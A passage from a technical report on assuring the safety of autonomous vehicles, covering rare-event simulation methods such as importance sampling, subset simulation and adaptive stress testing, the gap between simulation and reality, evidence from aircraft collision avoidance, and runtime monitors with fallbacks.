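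A general requirement for determinism could also make some systems worse. Random search can find good paths or lift schedules when there are too many possibilities to check them all, and a developer who had to abandon it might end up with a poorer planner. The developer could instead keep the planner and fix its random seed. This would satisfy the requirement and make failures easier to reproduce, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce collisions.

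Replying to the comment, Koopman agreed that non-deterministic systems are hard to make safe, and said that was why he was working on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Neither he nor the engineer offered data. Much of their disagreement depends on the kind of function they have in mind. The engineer acknowledged that railways can control their surroundings to some extent and have a known safe state, whereas the safe state of a car can change during a journey. A stop signal or an emergency brake controller can be simple enough for engineers to check completely, and requiring determinism is worthwhile in those cases.

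The team can limit a planner's random choices with a deterministic check, such as one that rejects every path passing within a metre of a detected pedestrian. The team can test this check exhaustively or prove it correct without knowing which path the planner will choose. The check still depends on the detector. For the detector, the team learns more by measuring how often a tiny change in the image turns a detection into a miss, because such changes happen on every drive.

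## Estimating rare failures by simulation

Suppose the taxi team searches its simulator for six months, finds 400 ways to make a taxi hit someone, and fixes all of them. The team still does not know how often the repaired taxis will hit people, because nobody knows how many other failures remain or how likely each one is on the road.

### Finding failures and estimating their probability

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance that makes the system break a safety requirement. A disturbance is anything engineers can vary in the simulated surroundings, such as sensor noise or the movements of another car. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under a model of those disturbances. Rare-event estimation estimates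 the total probability of all failures, and the survey calls this the important task for acceptance and certification.

A single failure can refute a claim. If one in 100 people who lie in the lane wears a reflective jacket, and the taxis hit everyone wearing one, the failure probability is at least 1 in 100, well above the taxi service's limit of 1 in 500. Falsification can give a lower bound on the failure probability, but a safety case needs an upper bound.

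Fixing the failures doesn't supply that upper bound. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes the "pesticide paradox", in which a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Suppose the taxi software has 100,000 defects, each causing one collision per 10 billion miles. Together they cause one collision every 100,000 miles, and fixing 400 of them lowers the rate by 0.4%.

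The number of failures found may not be informative either, because many test scenarios can be nearly identical. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios, of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that did not affect how the car drove.

### Why plain sampling takes too many runs

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to simulate encounters at their natural frequencies, count the collisions and divide by the number of runs. If the failure probability is *P*, then *n* runs produce about *nP* failures, and the standard error is about 1/√(*nP*) of the estimate. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the estimate therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs if the failure probability is one in a million.

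In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), each simulation of a lorry reacting to a car cutting in took about 47 seconds. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years on one machine and cost about $1.6 million at the paper's cloud computing price. Those runs would cover only one type of encounter and one software release.

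If the team only wants an upper bound of one in a million, the zero-failure bound requires 3 million runs without a failure.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then corrects for this in the calculation. Let *p(x)* be the natural probability of a set of conditions *x*, and *q(x)* its probability in the simulator. The estimate from *n* runs is:

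**P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)**

*I* is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio *p/q* is the weight of the run. If the simulator produces a condition 5,000 times as often as it occurs in real operation, each failure in that condition counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

Suppose the car ahead of a taxi brakes very hard in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the taxi then hits it 1 time in 100. The failure probability is one in a million, though the team doesn't know this. It simulates 10,000 encounters and makes the car ahead brake hard in half of them.

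| | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Natural probability | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Probability in the simulator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.0002 | about 2 |
| Runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Collisions | 50 | 0 |
| Collisions × weight | 0.01 | 0 |

Dividing 0.01 by 10,000 runs gives an estimated failure probability of one in a million, with a standard error of about 14% of that estimate. Plain sampling would need 50 million runs for the same precision.

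The saving depends on choosing *q* well. The ideal sampler would draw only failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so one run would give the exact answer. But *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) points out that engineers can't build this sampler without already knowing the failure probability. The cross-entropy method approximates it in stages. It simulates a batch of runs, fits a new distribution to the most dangerous of them, draws the next batch from that distribution, and repeats these steps until a batch contains plenty of failures.

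### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. For a probability of one in a million, the team can use six successive steps of one in ten:

1. It simulates 1,000 encounters at their natural frequencies and ranks them by the smallest gap between the taxi and the person.
2. It keeps the 100 encounters with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among these becomes the first threshold, which about one natural encounter in ten falls below.
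3. It copies the 100 encounters until it has 1,000 again and changes each copy at random. It rejects changes that bring the gap back above the threshold, and accepts the others in a way that preserves their natural relative frequencies.
4. It ranks the new encounters, sets a smaller threshold and repeats the process until the gap is zero, which is a collision.

The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares of runs that the team kept at each step. If the team keeps one run in ten each time and those kept at the sixth step are all collisions, the estimate is one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs at each step, its standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and reducing that to 10% would take about 32,000 runs in total. In practice more runs are needed, because the copies resemble one another and the team has to simulate every random change.

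The method needs a measurement that gets steadily worse as the system approaches the failure. Suppose the taxi stops three metres short of people in ordinary clothes but never detects people wearing one kind of jacket. The three-metre gap doesn't show that changing the clothes would cause a collision. The search will move towards scenarios with smaller gaps, perhaps those with people on wet roads, and may never try the jacket.

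### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures by training an adversary to disturb the system at each moment of a run. The adversary is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In Warner and colleagues' tests, the adversary added errors to a lorry's estimate of a neighbouring vehicle's position.

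The reward has two parts. At each step, the adversary receives the log probability of the error it adds. These values sum to the log probability of the whole sequence, so this part of the reward is higher for likely sequences. If the run ends without a collision, the adversary also receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. It therefore learns to cause collisions with errors that are as likely as possible.

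Warner and colleagues tested a commercial lorry planner from Torc Robotics. The planner had no collisions in 2,000 plain runs of a cut-in, whereas a simple textbook driver model collided in 40% of its runs. The trained adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. Another method, diffusion-based failure sampling, caused collisions in 3.1%. This method repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of the error sequences it has tried, then uses the model to generate new ones.

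Neither percentage is a failure rate for the lorry on the road, because the adversary chose the errors and the study did not weight the collisions by their natural probability. The plain runs give an upper bound of 0.15% on the probability of a collision per cut-in under the assumed sensor errors, but this is far too high to support a claim about rare collisions.

The method with the higher percentage is also not necessarily more useful. The adversary found a collision for about two cents of computing, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion method, but the adversary's collisions all followed a similar pattern. The diffusion method found more varied and more probable collisions. A team that wants a first failure quickly might choose the adversary, but it would need the diffusion method, or several differently trained adversaries, to see how the failures differ.

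Warner and colleagues then condensed 300 of the adversary's collisions into three typical error patterns. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried, so engineers have specific errors to investigate.

### Feng and colleagues' accelerated tests

A team can also use a trained adversary to estimate the probability of failure if it tracks how much weight each simulated failure should get. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the vehicles around the car under test to make dangerous moves, and weighted each crash by how likely those moves were in recorded human driving.

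The difficulty is that a drive consists of many decisions. In their highway simulation, each surrounding vehicle chose among 33 actions ten times a second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all these choices, so small changes compound. If the ratio for each decision had a standard deviation of 22%, then after 20 seconds of one vehicle's driving, 10,000 runs would carry less information than one ordinary run.

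Feng and colleagues avoided this by leaving nearly all the driving natural. Only the most critical vehicle made adversarial moves, at selected moments and with a probability that a neural network had learned. They also removed the uneventful parts of each drive from the training data, which is why they call the method dense. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and when those steps were kept, the network learned nothing useful.

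They set the same target for every test: a 90% confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate.

| Test | Natural tests needed | Accelerated tests needed | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
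| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the simulated two-lane highway, the trained vehicles made crashes about 20,000 times more frequent but reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100. The reduction was smaller because the weights made some crashes count for much more than others, so the accelerated tests needed about 290 crashes to match the precision of 30 natural ones.

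For the track tests, Feng and colleagues used a Lincoln MKZ that ran Autoware. The car drove on real tarmac while a computer fed it the positions of virtual vehicles, so hitting one did no damage. This tested the car's real brakes, steering and computer, but not whether its sensors could detect a real vehicle. The study also left out conditions such as weather.

The simulation estimates are better verified than the track estimates. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million simulated tests with natural traffic, and the crash rate agreed with the one from accelerated tests. At that rate, the natural tests produced only about 37 crashes, which is enough to check the overall rate but not the rate of an uncommon type of crash. The track estimates have no such check because it is not feasible to drive 25 million natural tests on a track.

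### Generated scenarios

Newer tools generate dangerous encounters instead of searching for disturbances in a fixed scenario, but they can easily produce crashes that no driver could have avoided. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* warns that pushing the surrounding vehicles to extremes, without regard to what the tested car can handle, gives highly erroneous results.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator trained to cause collisions that a careful and competent driver would have avoided. The main model of such a driver, which follows a UN regulation, avoided 88.7% of the collisions generated from urban traffic data, but only 57.5% of those at roundabouts. On the urban data, two other driver models avoided 79.7% and 97.1%, so the share depends noticeably on the choice of model.

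This filter helps engineers decide which collisions indicate a defect. But the taxi service can't use it to exclude collisions from its estimate, because its claim covers every fatal collision, whoever caused it.

*SevDiff* (Laughter, 2026) describes another generator, which produces encounters of a requested severity. The engineer specifies the minimum time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current speeds. For requests between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, every generated encounter came within half a second of the request. The output is 12 summary figures, such as average speeds and gaps. Laughter trained the model on 468 recorded interactions, only 19 of which had a minimum time to collision near one second.

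Laughter also weighted each severity level equally in training, so how often its model produces severe conflicts is not an estimate of how often they actually happen. The taxi team would have to estimate that frequency from recordings, then simulate how often the taxi fails at each severity. A generator adds variety to these simulations, but the estimated failure rate still depends on the recordings.

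### How a sampler misses failures

In the braking example, the team saw no collisions in its 5,000 gentle-braking runs and estimated a failure probability of one in a million. Suppose the taxi actually hits a gently braking car once in 100,000 encounters. The true failure probability would then be 11 in a million, but the team would still have a 95% chance of seeing no collisions in those runs. If it saw none, it would report an estimate 11 times too low, with a standard error of 14%.

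The zero-failure bound is more realistic. Running 5,000 gentle-braking simulations without a collision is consistent with a collision probability of up to 3 in 5,000, so the upper bound for the whole estimate is about 600 in a million. Lowering the gentle-braking part to one in a million would take 3 million gentle-braking runs. Importance sampling therefore greatly reduces the number of runs needed only if the team has another reason to believe that gentle braking is safe, such as a proof about the taxi's following distance.

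*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) proves that this kind of error can go unnoticed. In its example, one normally distributed quantity causes a failure when it is very high or very low, but the sampler concentrates on one side. For the taxis, this quantity could be the error in a cyclist's estimated position. Suppose a taxi hits the cyclist if the error exceeds 4 standard deviations to the right or 3.6 to the left, and the team centres its sampler on the right-hand threshold.

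The true failure probability is 191 in a million, and five-sixths of it comes from left-hand failures. The sampler has about one chance in 70 trillion of drawing a left-hand failure in any run, so after 10,000 runs the team would report about 32 in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly ±4% of that estimate. More runs would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

The formula remains unbiased because the sampler can in principle draw every failure. A left-hand failure, if drawn, would have a weight large enough to correct the average over very many repetitions of the study, but the team does the study only once.

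Arief and colleagues report that cross-entropy methods and subset simulation carry the same risk. Feng and colleagues encountered it when they tried a simpler way of training their surrounding vehicles. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the estimated crash rate was too low. They could tell because they had the natural tests for comparison.

### Checks for missed failures

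The team can check for missed regions in several ways, but each check has a blind spot.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the confidence interval | Too few runs near known failures | Any region the sampler has not visited |
| Size of the largest weights | An estimate that depends on a few runs | Regions without runs, which have no weights |
| Average weight of all runs, which should be close to 1 | A sampler that neglects much of ordinary driving | Small neglected regions |
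| Second search with another method or starting point | Failures that only one of the searches found | Failures that both searches missed |
| Planting a known defect in the software | A search too narrow to find it | Defects unlike the planted one |
| Drawing some runs at natural frequencies | Fairly common failures outside the sampler's focus | Failures too rare for that number of runs |

In the cyclist example, the average weight would usually be well below 1, because the sampler rarely draws the small errors that make up most real driving. If the team rightly took this as a warning and drew half its runs at natural frequencies, the average weight would return to about 1, but the team would still have a 45% chance of seeing no left-hand failure.

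It is still worth drawing some runs from the natural distribution. If a tenth are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10, so an unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate. Gao and Karniadakis similarly draw some samples from a second distribution, which spreads them far from the known failures, and gradually reduce its share as the method learns. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts subset simulation to systems with several separate failure regions. Such methods make a search less likely to miss a region, but they can't prove that it has found them all.

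Some researchers seek a guaranteed bound instead. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance sampling estimator with guarantees that hold for a finite number of runs. Such guarantees can be very loose when the weights are large. In the braking example, where the largest weight is about 2, Hoeffding's inequality would give a valid upper bound of 2.4% after 10,000 runs, which is far too high to be useful.

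Arief and colleagues get tighter bounds by adding the assumption that any conditions more extreme than those that cause a failure also cause a failure. They train a neural network to draw a boundary that encloses all the failures, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. The estimate is too high if the boundary is too generous, but it should not be too low if the assumption holds. The assumption is plausible for braking distance, since a taxi that can't stop within 20 metres can't stop within 15 metres either. It is less plausible for perception. The Honda in Kidd and Spivey's tests slowed down for plain clothes under street lighting but not for reflective strips, which a designer might well have considered the easier case.

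### Whether the result holds on the road

All these methods estimate how often the system fails in the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real ones. A simulator that is too easy misses real failures and creates false confidence, while one that is too hard or otherwise inaccurate creates false alarms, so engineers waste time on failures that would not happen on the road.

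Of these studies, 76% tried to reduce the difference between simulation and reality, and 94% reported some form of measurement or validation. But only 61 of the 235 used more than one kind of measurement, such as comparing both sensor data and the car's behaviour. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that making a simulator more realistic does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests will agree on whether the car passes. For example, a simulated street could look photorealistic but have the wrong tyre grip.

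Koopman, Kane and Black similarly ask developers to validate a simulator for the aspects that matter to the safety case. The taxi team therefore needs separate evidence of the simulator's validity for each use.

| What the team uses the simulator to estimate | What has to match reality | Physical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a taxi stops in time after detecting someone | Delays, brakes, tyre grip, load | Braking tests on wet and dry roads |
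| Whether the taxi detects someone lying down | Camera, radar and lidar data for different clothes and lighting | The same mannequin and lighting on a track and in the simulator |
| How often other drivers cut in, and how closely | Other drivers' behaviour | Recordings that the team did not use to build the simulator |

Paired tests provide the most direct evidence. The team stages a scenario on the track, reproduces it in the simulator, and compares when the taxi detected the mannequin, when it braked and how close it came. Because results can vary between runs, the team should repeat both versions and compare the spread as well as the average.

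Overall agreement between simulated and physical test results is a poor measure of how well a simulator predicts failures. If the taxi passes 99% of the physical tests, a simulator in which it always passes will match 99% of the results while missing every real failure. The team learns more from scenarios near the boundary between passing and failing, where a small modelling error can change the outcome.

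A team can partly automate choosing these scenarios. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, trained a classifier to predict when a fast, simple simulator would give the same result as a slow, detailed one. They used the slow simulator only where they expected the results to differ, and found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the slow simulator as when they used it for every test. The taxi team could choose its track tests in the same way, although *SimFusion* compared simulators only with each other.

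### Including simulator error in the final bound

Every real failure either also occurs in the simulator or does not. The real failure probability therefore has an upper bound with two parts:

**P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure that the simulator misses)**

Suppose the team uses simulation to show that the probability of hitting someone lying in the lane is below 1 in 2,000. To meet the limit of 1 in 500, it must also show that the probability of an impact the simulation misses is below 3 in 2,000. If it uses paired tests drawn at natural frequencies and counts only passes and failures, it needs 2,000 pairs with no missed failures. For 95% confidence in both bounds together, it needs nearly 2,500. But 1,500 physical tests without an impact would have supported the claim without any simulation.

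Simulation reduces the number of physical tests needed only if the team learns more from each pair of track and simulator runs than whether the results agree. Suppose that in 60 pairs the taxi stops an average of 10 cm closer to the mannequin on the track than in the simulator, with a standard deviation of 15 cm. The team can then treat every simulated run with a gap below 70 cm as a failure. Any other run would end in a real collision only if the difference exceeded 70 cm, which is 4 standard deviations above the average. If the differences are normally distributed, that happens about 3 times in 100,000.

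Sixty pairs can't confirm the shape of the distribution that far into the tail. Without the assumption of normality, they show only that differences above 70 cm occur in less than 5% of cases. The team needs physical reasons why larger differences are unlikely, such as measured limits on brake delay and tyre grip. The margin also covers only braking. If the real taxi fails to detect a person whom the simulated taxi detects, it may not brake at all, and an extra 70 cm won't help. Detection therefore needs its own term in the bound, with its own physical tests.

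The frequencies in the simulator can be wrong too. If cars ahead brake hard in 2 of 10,000 encounters instead of 1, the estimate in the braking example doubles. With importance sampling, the team can examine the effect of such an error by recalculating the weights, without repeating the runs. The team should report the highest estimate produced by any frequency that is consistent with its road data.

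Koopman, Kane and Black point out that simulation does not reduce the number of road miles needed to discover which rare events matter. Simulation does allow the team to collect much of the data for this with human-driven cars. If no car has recorded a situation and no engineer has thought of it, the simulator gives it a probability of zero, and the weights cannot correct that.

### Simulation as evidence for aircraft collision avoidance

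Aviation has accepted a safety system partly on the basis of simulated encounters. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. On 20 September 2018, RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that in large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. A near mid-air collision is when two aircraft are simultaneously within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

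Mid-air collisions are so rare that counting them would take far too long to show whether a new collision avoidance system is safe. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the present rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so even if all of them used the new system, it would take 26 years without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no worse.

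Engineers calculate a risk ratio by simulating the same encounters with and without the system, then dividing the probability of a near mid-air collision with it by the probability without it. If the simulation uses importance sampling, they weight each near collision. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS cuts the collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, a risk ratio of about 0.125. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) applies this calculation to pilots who avoid each other by sight. It also separates near collisions that the avoidance measures failed to prevent from those they caused. An average improvement could otherwise hide a manoeuvre that creates a new danger.

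This evidence is more credible than a typical driving simulation, partly because the encounters come from shared models of real air traffic. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) reports that one of these models draws on nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States, and describes the encounter sets as generally accepted standards. A developer therefore can't simply choose encounters that favour its own system.

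Comparing ACAS X with an established system, TCAS, also helps because some errors in the model cancel out. If the model makes every kind of dangerous encounter twice as common as it really is, the numbers of near collisions under TCAS and under ACAS X both double, and their ratio stays the same. The ratio would still be wrong if the model left out a kind of encounter that ACAS X handled badly.

The task is also easier to simulate than city driving. Collision avoidance systems act mainly in the last minute before a possible collision, after airspace design and air traffic control have separated most aircraft. The version of ACAS X that replaces TCAS works with the tracks of nearby aircraft and chooses from a limited set of vertical manoeuvres. Engineers have to model errors in range, bearing and altitude, but not how a wet coat appears in a camera image at night.

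The encounter simulations estimated how much ACAS X reduced the risk on average. Engineers also used adaptive stress testing to find likely near collisions that remained with the system and see how they happened. *Adaptive Stress Testing* says that understanding this remaining risk was important for certification and for improving the design.

The taxi team could borrow the method by running releases 6 and 7 through the same scenarios, preferably from a set that an outside body maintains. Many simulator errors would affect both releases, so the comparison would be more reliable than either release's estimated failure rate alone. It could support a claim that release 7 is safer than release 6, but the claim of at most one fatal collision per 100 million miles would still need an absolute rate. The team would also have to repeat the comparison for every update. Katz and colleagues note that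 even small changes to TCAS require extensive analysis before approval.

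## Monitors and fallbacks that limit the harm of rare failures

The taxi team may never be able to show that its driving system is unlikely enough to hit a person lying in the lane. It can instead accept that the driving system sometimes fails, and try to show that a simpler component detects these failures and brings the taxi to a lower-risk state in time. This argument helps only if the simpler component is easier to assure and still works when the driving system fails.

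### The monitor and actuator pair

Engineers call this arrangement a monitor and actuator pair. The actuator is the complex component, in this case the software that detects, plans and steers. The monitor only checks whether the taxi is about to break a safety condition. If it is, a switch transfers control to a fallback, such as a separate brake controller.

Aircraft guidelines suggest that a system needing the highest level of assurance can combine a monitor built to that level with a main component built two levels lower, according to *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012).

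A monitor can miss a dangerous failure if it only checks that the software meets its requirements. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A computer had given the fuel pumps correct commands, but a fault kept the commands from reaching them. A monitor that compared the commands with the software's requirements would have detected nothing wrong. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring conditions from the safety case, such as how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. The taxi's monitor should therefore check the taxi's distance from people rather than whether the planner followed its specification.

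| Part | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| Monitor's sensing | It detects the hazard early enough, especially when the driving system fails |
| Monitor's check | It raises an alarm whenever the sensor readings break the safety condition |
| Switch | The driving system cannot block or override the fallback |
| Fallback | It reaches a lower-risk state from every situation in which the monitor may trigger it |

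### Safety envelopes

The safety envelope is the set of states from which the fallback can still prevent the harm. For example, a taxi is travelling at 40 mph on a dry road, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. If braking starts half a second after detection, the taxi covers 9 metres in that time and another 27 while braking. The monitor therefore has to detect someone lying in the lane at least 36 metres away. On a wet road, where braking slows the taxi by only 4 metres per second every second, that distance rises to 49 metres. If the taxi's sensor first detects the person at 30 metres, the taxi hits them at about 18 mph even on the dry road.

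At each check, the monitor calculates whether the taxi could still stop in time if it waited until the next check to brake. If not, it triggers the brakes immediately. Engineers can prove that this rule keeps the taxi inside the envelope whatever the planner does, so they don't have to analyse the planner. The proof depends on assumptions about the brakes, the delay and the movements of other people. Someone lying still is an easy case, but for a cyclist the team has to assume a limit on how fast they can swerve. Setting this limit high makes the taxi brake needlessly, but the proof doesn't hold for cyclists who swerve faster than the limit.

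*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a backup controller with a known region of states in which it can keep the system safe indefinitely. The main controller gets more freedom because it may leave that region, but only if it first shows that its plan is safe. Engineers can either spend more effort on the backup controller during design or have the main controller prove more while driving.

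### When the monitor and the driving system fail together

The team's limit is one death per 1,000 encounters with people lying in the lane. To be cautious, the team counts every failure that the monitor misses as a death. If the driving system fails in 1 of 100 encounters and the monitor misses 1 in 10 of those failures, 1 encounter in 1,000 ends in a missed failure, which just meets the limit.

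This calculation requires the monitor's miss rate in encounters where the driving system fails. A supplier may instead quote the monitor's average miss rate over all encounters, which barely narrows the range of possible results.

| Overlap in 100,000 encounters | Driving system fails | Monitor misses | Both fail | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| As expected if unrelated | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
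| Complete | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the monitor catches nothing that matters, although its average is the same.

Some overlap is likely because the same encounters are hard for both components. Suppose a tenth of the people wear dark clothes on wet tarmac. The driving system fails for 10% of them and the monitor misses 55%. For everyone else, the driving system never fails and the monitor misses 5%. The average rates are still 1 in 100 for the driving system and 1 in 10 for the monitor, and the two components fail independently within each group. Even so, 5.5 encounters in 1,000 end in an uncaught failure.

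The overlap can also change when developers improve the driving system. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) paired a neural network that drove a simulated car with a lidar monitor that used no machine learning. They recorded the network's crashes, then replayed them to see which the monitor's emergency braking would have prevented.

In the lightest traffic, further training cut the network's own crash rate from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. But the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. It prevented 57% of them, compared with 76% before the training, so the crash rate of the whole car rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the car crashed 0.174 times per kilometre after the training. A team that assumed the monitor was as effective as before would have predicted 0.107, which is 39%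 too low.

The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not that it is common. That possibility is enough to rule out testing the monitor once and reusing its miss rate for every later release.

Measuring the right miss rate takes many encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1 in 10 of the driving system's failures, the team needs to observe 29 failures, and the monitor must catch them all. At one failure per 100 encounters, collecting them would take about 2,900 encounters, nearly as many as the 3,000 needed to test the whole taxi directly. The monitor reduces testing only if the team can collect failures faster, for instance by importance sampling in a simulator.

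### A monitor that may be perfect

For monitors that are simple enough, Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem of overlapping failures by replacing the monitor's failure rate with the probability that it is not perfect. A perfect monitor, in their sense, has no design fault that would ever make it fail. They treat hardware failures separately.

Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, where either of two channels could shut down the reactor. The main channel had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands. The other channel was hard-wired and so simple that engineers might plausibly have claimed it had no design faults.

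The argument has three steps:

1. A perfect monitor catches every failure of the main channel. The system can therefore fail only if the main channel fails and the monitor is not perfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the main channel. The argument assumes this worst case.
3. The monitor either has a fault or does not, and this stays the same from one encounter to the next. If the main channel's failure probability is known, learning that the monitor is imperfect does not change the chance that the main channel fails in a particular encounter. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

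**P(system fails) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(monitor is not perfect)**

The formula doesn't assume that the two channels fail independently. Step 2 already allows their failures to coincide completely.

If the driving system fails in 1 of 100 encounters and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. If that chance is 1 in 10, the bound is 1 in 1,000, which meets the taxi team's limit. But every taxi has the same monitor, so this bound allows a 10% chance that the whole fleet has uncaught failures in 1 of 100 encounters, ten times the limit.

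The channels can still share a cause of failure, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for shared causes and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible, conservative value for a two-channel shutdown system. For a monitor that shares sensors or other equipment with the main channel, they add the rate at which that equipment causes failures.

Evidence that a monitor is perfect can come from a formal proof, close analysis of the code and failure-free tests. A single failure disproves the claim, and the engineers then have to replace the monitor.

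This result cannot be applied to a monitor as a whole if the monitor has to recognise people. Its developers know that it will miss someone eventually, so the probability that it is not perfect is 1, and the bound is no better than the driving system's own failure rate. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but a monitor that misses one failure in ten is far from quasi-perfect.

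The team can still apply the result to the part of the monitor that compares a measured distance with the stopping distance. Whether the measured distance is right varies from one encounter to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability, not perfection. If the switch and fallback always work, the taxi's bound has two parts:

**P(uncaught failure) ≤ P(driving system fails and monitor's sensing misses) + P(driving system fails) × P(check is not perfect)**

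If the sensing misses 1 in 10 of the driving system's failures, the first part alone uses up the limit of 1 in 1,000, even if the check is proved correct.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A distance check is useless for a person whom no sensor detects. Developers therefore add monitors that look for signs that perception has become unreliable. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types and built one of each for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

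- An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for a normal approach.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects values that were extreme in the training data.
- A model-error monitor compares the network's internal values with those it produced when it detected runways correctly.

These monitors can give different results even when both work correctly. Blurring an image doesn't change the aircraft's position, so the ODD monitor has nothing to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives examples from traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be unfamiliar to the network. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data,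 which a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to flag.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) shows how much this last problem matters. The study tried to predict when YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, would miss a person in a photograph. It adapted three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs and tested them against a monitor trained on examples of YOLOv8's misses. This monitor compares YOLOv8's internal values with those of a general-purpose image network and rejects the photograph if the two diverge.

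In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a monitor rates a random photograph with a missed person as more suspicious than a random one with nobody missed. Guessing would score 50%. The last two columns show what share of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted were found by YOLOv8. The monitor was set to reject 5% of the ordinary photographs in which YOLOv8 missed nobody.

| Monitor | Ranking accuracy, ordinary photos | Ranking accuracy, unusual images | People found, ordinary photos | People found, unusual images |
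|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Three unfamiliar-input detectors | 52.5–54.3% | 52.4–68.9% | 65.1–65.5% | 29.8–32.8% |
| Trained failure predictor | 92.9% | 80.3% | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the unfamiliar-input detectors predicted YOLOv8's misses barely better than guessing, because most of the misses involved nothing unfamiliar. The trained predictor did much better, though the comparison favours it because only it was trained on labelled misses. YOLOv8 still missed 15.5% of the people in the photographs the predictor accepted.

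Most of the unusual images were cartoons, sketches, paintings and the like, which have little relevance to a taxi's operation. Bad weather is more relevant, and the predictor raised the share of people found in those conditions from 66.1% to 71.4%, a much smaller gain than on ordinary photographs.

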